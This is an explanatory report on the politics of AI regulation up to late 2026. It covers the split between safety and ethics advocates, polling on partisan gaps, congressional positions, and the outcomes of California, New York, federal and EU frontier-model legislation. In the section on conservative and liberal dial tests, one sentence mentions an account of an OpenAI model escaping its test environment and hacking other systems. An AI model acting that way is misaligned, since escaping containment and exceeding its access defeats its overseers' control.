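Bristow and colleagues call the division between AI safety and AI ethics advocates a false binary, because many people hold views from both sides and the two groups support many of the same policies. But they find that safety advocates think it likely that someone will eventually build systems that people can't control, while ethics advocates consider this negligible or impossible for the foreseeable future. Safety advocates also tend to count benefits and harms to everyone, including future generations, while ethics advocates give priority to people who are already disadvantaged.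 The two groups can therefore agree on a law and still compete over how to spend a limited budget.

The probability of an AI catastrophe remains unsettled. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects that advocates first treat superintelligence as a possibility and then let it constrain every other policy choice, as if its arrival were certain. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Both points can be right, because a small chance of extinction deserves attention but does not mean that every other policy must wait until the probability is settled.

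Ethics advocates often say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, a claim that is easier to test than other parts of the dispute. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about either catastrophic risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none.

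Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause such immediate harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a possible sign that the headlines distracted them from those harms. That drop was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. People in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

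The experiments address only part of the complaint. Survey respondents can worry about two things at once, but foundations have limited money and legislative committees have limited time for hearings. It would take a study of budgets and agendas to find out whether extinction warnings have drawn money and officials' time away from present harms.

Hoes announced the findings online with the phrase "sci-fi doom." *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post sympathetic to extinction concerns, called that label obnoxious but accepted the result, which was easy to do because it supported the safety side. A better test of openness to opposing evidence would be whether an ethics advocate gave up the distraction argument because of the findings.

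Some safety campaigners now want to talk mainly about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and that existential risk performed worst in every demographic group. They hope that public pressure over everyday harms will produce laws that also reduce catastrophic risks. This strategy could bring the two groups together, but it could also confirm the suspicion that safety campaigners choose their subjects for tactical reasons.

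### Frames tested on conservatives and liberals

Few studies test whether the same description of AI risk affects conservatives and liberals differently. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held separate focus groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used dials to record their reactions to messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence of arguments for safety rules worked with all four groups. The sequence began with present problems such as lost jobs, data centers and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turned to future catastrophes. Focus groups can show that a message does not immediately repel one side, but they can't measure how many people it would persuade.

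Battiston and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a much larger experiment. The effects of the political statements they showed participants did not differ significantly by ideology. The effects had also disappeared when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later. Those who had read a statement wanted the same policies as those who had not. A single message apparently has no lasting effect, though a debate that continues for years might.

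In another experiment, with a representative sample of 2,142 Americans, positive messages about AI's effects on the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, 2025).

The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* showed US voters statements about AI without saying who made them. Thirty-two percent agreed with Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31 percent disagreed. One of the two statements with the highest net agreement was a warning that AI is installing a rich and powerful elite.

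None of these studies attached a Republican or Democratic name to the same warning about AI, so they show how people respond before they learn which side their party takes. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered experiment scheduled for August to November 2026, comes somewhat closer. Participants think about AI in terms of different parts of their identity, such as their economic position, and then divide $100 among four organizations that address different effects of AI.

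### Whether the camps can still bargain

Ball thinks the damage is already visible among specialists. His October 2025 essay *Turning a Blind Eye*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, says that negative polarization makes productive compromise impossible. It also leads each camp to focus on the other's best-known campaigns and bills, while defenders of the status quo continue to shape policy with less scrutiny. In a longer version, Ball (2025) discusses several new California AI laws that had received little attention.

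"Impossible" is too strong, as the passage of SB 53 suggests. His point about attention is more convincing. In 2024, Arnold and Toner made a similar point about safety and ethics advocates, arguing that their feud left industry lobbyists with less opposition. They listed policies that both groups could support for their own reasons, including independent audits, public reporting of AI incidents, better methods for measuring risk, and clear liability for developers.

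In *The Future and Its Friends*, Ball (2025) proposes an alliance between accelerationists and safety advocates. He argues that both groups want the benefits of AI and will face opposition from people who want to protect existing institutions from change. He suggests starting with federal preemption of problematic state laws. Accelerationists already want preemption, so safety advocates would reasonably ask for something in return, such as a binding federal standard for frontier developers. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht warns advocates who would rather let the accelerationists fail not to count that failure as their own victory.

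Governments do not always choose between the two camps. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 praised the absence of burdensome regulation but also asked companies to give federal officials access to advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. The Internet Governance Project calls this combination incoherent. It could also show that officials can take something from each side, even though the advocates refuse to.

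### What the public learns from the fight

Public conflict can inform people if it brings out arguments and evidence they would otherwise miss. An event at Harvard in March 2026 was a small test of this. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk on why superhuman AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised counterarguments in a conversation of about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

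*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI development went largely unimpeded, rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. Among the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers.

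The event changed minds, but the survey did not measure whether anyone understood the subject better. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker co-wrote the study. Attendees may have become more confident after about an hour because they learned something or only because they heard a good advocate. The experts may have resisted because they knew the counterarguments or because they had already taken a side.

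After years of public argument, many people still lack basic knowledge of the technology. Only 24 percent of the control group in Battiston and colleagues' experiment knew that systems such as ChatGPT work by prediction. The other options were that they follow fixed rules or copy the human brain. The survey can't show whether even fewer people would have known this without the controversy.

Direct debate between experts has not produced agreement either. Koçak and colleagues describe an earlier project in which opposing specialists worked together for months but barely moved closer. The specialists did identify which forecasts and causes they disagreed about, which helps people who have not chosen a side. Someone who knows that LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about how gradually AI's abilities will grow can compare their views with what happens, but someone who has heard only the labels "doomer"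 and "Luddite" cannot.

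## How divided voters and legislators are on AI

Specialists can fight bitterly over AI while most voters agree. Four measurements help show whether the public is polarized on an issue. The first is the distance between the parties' average views. The second is the spread of views within each party, since parties with different averages can still overlap heavily. The third is the trend over time, which shows whether the parties are moving apart. The fourth is how much people care, because politicians can safely ignore a wide gap on an issue that doesn't affect how anyone votes.

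A large majority is not polarization if both parties share it. In three hypothetical countries, each with two parties of equal size, a pollster asks whether AI companies should have to test their models before release. If a share *p* of Party A and a share *q* of Party B say yes, two random members of Party A disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and a random member of Party A disagrees with a random member of Party B with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*).

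| Invented country | Party A: yes | Party B: yes | Two A members disagree | Two B members disagree | An A and a B member disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared majority | 80% | 75% | 32% | 38% | 35% |
| Split between the parties | 90% | 10% | 18% | 18% | 82% |
| Split inside both parties | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the country with a shared majority, party barely predicts a person's answer. The other two countries would both split 50–50, but party explains the disagreement in only one of them.

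### American voters lean toward caution

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said "too fast."

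The 22-point gap is substantial, but Republicans differ among themselves about whether AI is moving too fast about as much as they differ from Democrats. At the polled rates, a random Democrat and a random Republican would disagree 48 percent of the time, and two random Republicans would disagree 50 percent of the time. The Republican majority is also thin. The poll's margin of error was 2.9 points for the whole sample and larger for one party alone, and Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe the Republican share as only about half.

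The parties were closer on goals. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, with similar shares in both parties. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm. Human control was easy to endorse, though, because the poll did not ask people to accept slower growth or a weaker position against China in exchange.

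Answers also depend on how pollsters word their questions. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys, all based on random samples, and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose a middle answer. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 34 percent expected more good. An advocate could cite very different levels of enthusiasm for AI from these two polls, but neither found a majority with a positive view.

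In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of respondents said they were concerned that future AI might threaten human survival. About half of that group were only "somewhat" concerned, so the 73 percent may include people who do not expect a catastrophe.

### The parties have traded places

Pew has asked about concern and excitement since 2021, so the party gap can be tracked over time. The 2021 wording differed slightly, but Pew treats the results as one trend. The table combines figures from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) and Roser.

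| Year | Democrats more concerned than excited | Republicans more concerned than excited | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | mid-40s | Republicans, by about 15 points |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | Republicans, by 13 |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | Democrats, by 1 |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | Democrats, by 7 |

The gap between the parties in concern about AI was about half as large in 2026 as in 2021, before ChatGPT. But it has been growing again since 2025, and it now runs in the same direction as the parties' usual disagreement over regulating business.

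Republican concern fell between 2023 and 2025, a period that includes the party's return to power. That fits the idea that people worry less about a technology when their own side is in charge of it. But Democratic concern also rose while Joe Biden was president, so the change of government cannot fully explain the shifts.

Trust in regulators shows a similar reversal. In February 2026, Democrats were more skeptical than Republicans of the federal government's ability to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*). So someone who wants strict rules may still doubt the officials who would write and enforce them.

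### How wide the gaps are

In *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why*, the consultancy Penta Group reviews several 2026 polls, citing four pollsters, and concludes that the party gap on AI holds steady at 11 to 14 points. The widest gap comes from a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 4,531 people about the threat to jobs, which da Costa also reports in *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*. Other polls show both smaller and larger gaps.

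| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are "very serious" | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov, September |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | AP-NORC, September |
| Worried about losing jobs to AI | 61% | 47% | 14 | Reuters/Ipsos |
| Trust in government to regulate AI | no figure | no figure | 13 | Pew |
| Require a safety review before release | no figure | no figure | 12 | AI Policy Institute |
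| Favor a national halt to new data centers | 66% | 55% | 11 | Heatmap News |
| Who is to blame for rising electricity costs | no figure | no figure | 11 | Pew |
| More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | 7 | Pew, June |
| AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 | YouGov, May–June |

Penta Group argues that the parties converge on physical questions, such as where to build data centers, and diverge on abstract ones, such as jobs and trust. Its polling is weak evidence for this, because the gaps it compares, 11 and 14 points, are close in size and come from different pollsters asking different questions.

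On the questions about speed, YouGov (2026) found the parties 5 points apart around the start of June, and AP-NORC found them 22 points apart in September. Opinion may have moved over the summer, but the results may also differ because YouGov surveys volunteers from an online panel, while AP-NORC recruits its panel at random.

The largest gap in the table is on a question about how serious AI's risks are, from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Voters in both parties worry about AI, but more Democrats seem to worry a lot. Among all Americans, strong views are mostly negative. In the Ipsos survey that Roser cites, 17 percent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent called it "extremely good."

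None of these questions asked people to rank AI against prices or health care, so they measure how people feel about AI but not whether it decides their votes. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party on AI, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent trusted the Republicans more. Only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own party. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll from the same month. Voters who trust neither party may be slow to follow either party's leaders on AI.

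### Risk and ideology in other countries

Americans seem gloomier about AI than people in most other places. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries. But people can like AI and still fear its effects. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that a Pew survey, also of 37 countries, found pessimism about jobs and economic inequality.

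Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that people who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more strongly, while left–right ideology made no significant difference to support. Their survey covered 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The polling firm Dynata recruited at least 2,000 people in each country in December 2025, using quotas for age, gender and education.

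The participants also chose between invented proposals in a conjoint experiment, which measures how much each feature of a proposal affects people's choices. The proposals put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Proposals that put safety first had a 12-point advantage over those that put innovation first, about four times the effect of either other feature. Americans were among those who preferred safety most strongly, but they had no clear preference between national and international rules.

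The finding about ideology has two weaknesses. The statistical model compared people who saw AI as equally risky. If party leaders influence how risky AI seems, as the gap in YouGov's September poll might suggest, this comparison would hide some of the effect of politics. The experiment avoids this problem because Lundgren and Tallberg compared the choices of left-leaning and right-leaning participants directly, and again found no difference. But both tests pooled seven countries, so if the right favors regulation more than the left in one country and less in another, the two effects could cancel out.

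An older German survey is a reason to take that possibility seriously. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed June 2023 telephone interviews with 1,506 people using a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each answer to the other answers that help predict it. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment, measured by voting intention, and on whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. The researchers did not allow for views on AI shaping voting intention, so the model cannot show which came first.

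Lundgren and Tallberg have newer data and nearly ten times as many participants, but the German survey used a random sample. The studies suggest that perceived risk matters in many countries and that the role of ideology varies, so American party gaps may not be a good guide to opinion elsewhere.

### Congress divides over data centers

Newsweek rated members of Congress on AI from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). *Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade* (2026) says the scorecard covers 537 members and draws on votes, bill sponsorships and public statements. The party averages were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). But on data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

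That 1.67-point difference is about two-fifths of the scale. On national security, Democrats averaged 3.9 and Republicans 4.4, a difference of 0.5 points.

An average score can hide divisions within a party, since a party of moderates and a party split equally between skeptics and boosters would both score 3. The scale also doesn't separate skeptics by their reasons, so a member who opposes data centers because of electricity bills can get the same score as one who fears human extinction. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reports that lawmakers were finding little agreement on what to do about AI's risks. The state legislators in Jacobson and colleagues' survey had similarly disagreed about binding rules.

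The evidence on individual members is also uneven. Congress has held few votes on AI, so the evidence comes largely from what members choose to say. A reporter for the news site NOTUS found enough material to classify only 256 members, fewer than half as many as Newsweek rated. Some of Newsweek's scores may rest on very little evidence.

NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* also reached a different conclusion, finding the results strikingly partisan. The reporter classified each member's overall attitude to AI as positive, negative or mixed, and called the method subjective. The reporter counted one Republican senator's article supporting easier permits for AI infrastructure as a sign of a positive attitude. If many classifications relied on similar evidence, the NOTUS count may mostly reflect the same division over data centers that Newsweek measured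 separately.

Concern about the most extreme risks seems less partisan. *What Washington Says About AGI* used language models to score public statements by members of Congress about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability. Few members had taken the idea seriously in public, and those who had were not concentrated in one party. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, November 2026) counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. The AI model Claude assigned the first grades, and Amram checked nearly all of the Senate grades but fewer of the House grades. The two projects used different scoring rules, so comparing them doesn't show how quickly concern has grown. Taking the risk seriously in public also doesn't commit a member to any particular bill.

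### Whether the data center fight is spreading

Republican legislators are more supportive of building data centers than many of their voters are. Their average score leans toward building, while 55 percent of Republicans in the Heatmap poll wanted a national halt. Seven in ten Americans told Gallup in May that they would oppose an AI data center in their own community. Republicans in Congress may be following Donald Trump more than their voters. In August, he wrote that communities could only reject data centers if they wanted to be "backwards and poor."

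If Carmines and Stimson's theory applies, voters could eventually follow their parties. Republicans who now want a halt might drop the idea as they learn that their party opposes it, and Democrats might grow more hostile to AI in general. Opinion of AI companies may already have divided by party. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats had similar views of the companies in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had almost no favorable view of them. The parties were closer on the technology itself, with 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats saying their opinion of AI had improved over the past year.

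There is little sign so far that data centers have made the rest of AI policy partisan. Democratic concern about AI was rising before data centers became a major campaign issue, and the two parties in Congress still have similar average positions on safety and regulation. Members of both parties can work together even on data centers. In June, Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley signed a letter demanding that operators disclose their energy use. The same month, a House committee approved an AI security bill 29 to 0, according to Penta Group. However, disclosure and security are easier to agree on than limits on construction.

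The public conflict between the two camps therefore represents voters poorly, since most are wary of AI and few are enthusiastic. Some of the contrast may reflect social position as well as party. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs emphasized safety less than everyone else. Public caution also does not guarantee cautious laws, as Americans who wanted labels on genetically modified food found in 1999.

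## Which camp has won the legislative fights

Neither camp has won outright. By December 2026 the risk-focused camp had helped pass laws on advanced AI in California, New York and the EU, but in both states it gave up the demands that developers disliked most. The accelerationist camp had helped stop a stricter California bill, then failed several times to get Congress to override state laws. Congress had not passed a law regulating frontier models either.

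### California: liability fails and disclosure passes

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose failures led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

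The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Opponents argued that Congress should set the rules, and that liability would discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and alter. Positions on the bill did not follow party lines. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed it, while Elon Musk, who was backing Trump for president, supported it.

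Wiener weakened the bill in August, partly at Anthropic's request. He dropped plans for a new state agency, removed criminal penalties for lying to the state, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. The legislature passed this version, but Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

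That objection is hard to reconcile with Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 a year later. That law also applies only to models that take enormous computing power to train, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 differs mainly in what it requires of companies. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and they must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it creates no new liability for a catastrophe itself. An earlier version also required independent audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final vote.

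The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared California's SB 53 with bills in New York and Michigan and found that all three would make major developers publish their safety and security protocols. It attributes the shift from liability toward transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

### New York moves to California's standard

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version was stricter than SB 53. It prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

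Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced much of the text with language modeled on California's law, removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept some stricter provisions. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, far sooner than California usually requires, and the state is setting up an office to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

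The amended act is a gain for the risk-focused camp because New York had no law on frontier models before. But the legislature had passed a stronger version, and the governor got its strictest provision removed by threatening a veto.

### The ban on state laws

While these bills were pending, accelerationists were trying to stop all such state laws at once. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, without setting federal safety rules in its place.

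Republicans had chosen a budget bill because it could pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. But the Byrd rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of such bills. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition that states would have to meet to get funds from a federal broadband program, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported in June.

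That solved the procedural problem, but most state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worried about children's safety and about musicians, whose voices her state had protected from AI imitation. She negotiated a shorter, five-year ban with exceptions, decided that the exceptions were too weak, and sponsored the amendment to remove the ban. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1.

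The margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban. Ted Cruz, its leading sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose, and many other Republicans probably did the same. Supporters soon tried again. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. House leaders hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, but the negotiators left it out.

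President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some broadband money. Trump also used the order to request a proposal that Congress could pass.

The push for preemption needed Congress because a president cannot cancel a state law by order. Preemption has to come from a federal statute, an agency using power that a statute gives it, or the Constitution. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has relied on this point in its campaign. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the president's executive order.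 The order may still have discouraged some legislators, since a state that expects a lawsuit or a loss of funds has a reason to wait. That effect would not show up in a list of laws passed and repealed.

### The price of preemption rises in 2026

In 2025 supporters of preemption offered states almost nothing in return. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined preemption with federal safety rules. It would have overridden state laws on the development of frontier models for three years. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists training requirements, evaluation standards and release conditions among the rules that states would lose. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a guide from the law firm DLA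 Piper, lists three state laws on frontier developers that the draft could override.

Both camps had complaints about the House draft bill. The White House was skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). A safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The lawyer Charlie Bullock called the safety rules the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the preemption of state laws was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good unless Congress changed it.

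On July 23, seven weeks after publishing the draft, the sponsors introduced its section on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presented the bill as a national framework based on risk. Its preemption was narrower than the draft's. According to *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, the bill would preempt new state laws on third-party audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, while mostly leaving states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI.

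Those three subjects cover most of what the California and New York laws do, so a clause that looks narrow next to a ten-year ban could still have stopped other states from passing similar laws.

*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that many Democrats considered the clause unacceptable and that party leaders resented Trahan for bypassing them. Senator Maria Cantwell, who was in line to chair the Commerce Committee, published an alternative plan that called for constant oversight of frontier models and did not discuss preemption. Adam Thierer, a longtime critic of technology regulation, replied that there would be no compromise unless Cantwell took preemption seriously.

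Other bills fared no better. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) had reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Six days later, Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) described the chance to act before the midterms as essentially gone. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited legislators' lack of agreement and Trump's continued opposition to regulation.

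### Three federal bills without preemption

By early December three proposals to regulate frontier models were before Congress. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them for Transformer, a newsletter that openly favors strong rules. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

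Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organizations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of research. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill's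 measures would not take effect for 18 months, a delay they call the bill's biggest problem.

Removing preemption changed who was willing to sponsor a bill. Obernolte, who led the first FRONTIER Act, is not formally a sponsor of the new one, though Trahan says they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who likes that it leaves room for states to set their own safeguards. Its Democratic sponsor Sara Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

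None of the three is law. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, which meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) estimated in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 House members. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to pass most bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

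Hashim expects a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the same veto. Londono argues that Congress should write a light law because the administration prefers light regulation. Both writers want what they predict or recommend. The strict bills have so far done their sponsors little harm.

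### Europe: duties for general-purpose models

The EU had settled its main fight before SB 1047 reached Newsom. The Commission's original AI Act, proposed in April 2021, regulated particular uses of AI, such as software for hiring or policing, but had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. After ChatGPT appeared, the EU "scrambled to modify" the act, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* puts it, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on the companies that build these models.

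In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed to replace those duties with codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, start-ups that hoped to compete with American companies, had lobbied against strict rules for models. The three governments argued that the act should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Parliament's negotiators refused to give up binding rules, and the dispute nearly kept the act from passing.

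The compromise of December 2023 created two levels of duties:

1. Every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Open models are exempt from some of this.
2. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

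The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The codes still have a smaller role, since a company can follow an official one to show that it is obeying the law. Parliament approved the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

The EU went further than California or New York by giving developers a legal duty to reduce catastrophic risks. California mainly requires developers to publish how they manage those risks and then follow what they have published. The EU did not adopt licensing, however, so a developer can release a model without the Commission's permission.

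### Which demands survive

| Contest | What the risk-focused side wanted | What its opponents wanted | Outcome | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (2023–24) | Binding duties on developers | Codes of conduct with no initial penalties | The EU adopted binding duties at two levels | Purely voluntary rules |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety plans, yearly audits, shutdown ability, liability | No state law | Newsom vetoed it | The whole bill |
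| California SB 53 (2025) | Published frameworks, incident reports, audits | Lighter duties or a single national rule | Newsom signed it | Audits |
| New York RAISE Act (2025–26) | Safety plans, incident reports, a ban on releasing dangerous models | Lighter duties or a single national rule | Hochul signed it on condition of amendments | The release ban and 90 percent of the maximum fines |
| Ban on state AI laws (2025) | No ban | A ten-year ban | The Senate removed it, 99–1 | The whole ban |
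| Defense bill (late 2025) | No preemption | Preemption of state AI laws | Negotiators left preemption out | The whole proposal |
| Executive order (December 2025) | No federal action against state laws | Lawsuits and funding conditions | Trump signed it, but it cannot cancel state laws | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act draft and first FRONTIER Act (2026) | Federal safety rules without preemption | Preemption with few federal duties | Neither became law | Preemption, first narrowed and then removed |
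| Revised FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts (December 2026) | Evaluations and power to block models | Lighter federal rules that override the states | None is law | Not yet settled |

Every law that passed kept requirements for disclosure and incident reporting. CSIS also sees a consensus forming around safety frameworks that companies write, follow and publish. These duties cost companies relatively little, and several leading developers had published such frameworks voluntarily before any state required it. States can now enforce commitments that companies could previously abandon, which is a real change but a smaller one than a list of new laws might suggest.

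Proposals to let someone stop or punish a model release did much worse in the states. California's proposed liability and audit rules failed, as did New York's proposed release ban. Accelerationists also won limits on who has to comply. The main duties fall on a handful of very large developers, and start-ups, whose survival is central to the accelerationist argument, are mostly exempt.

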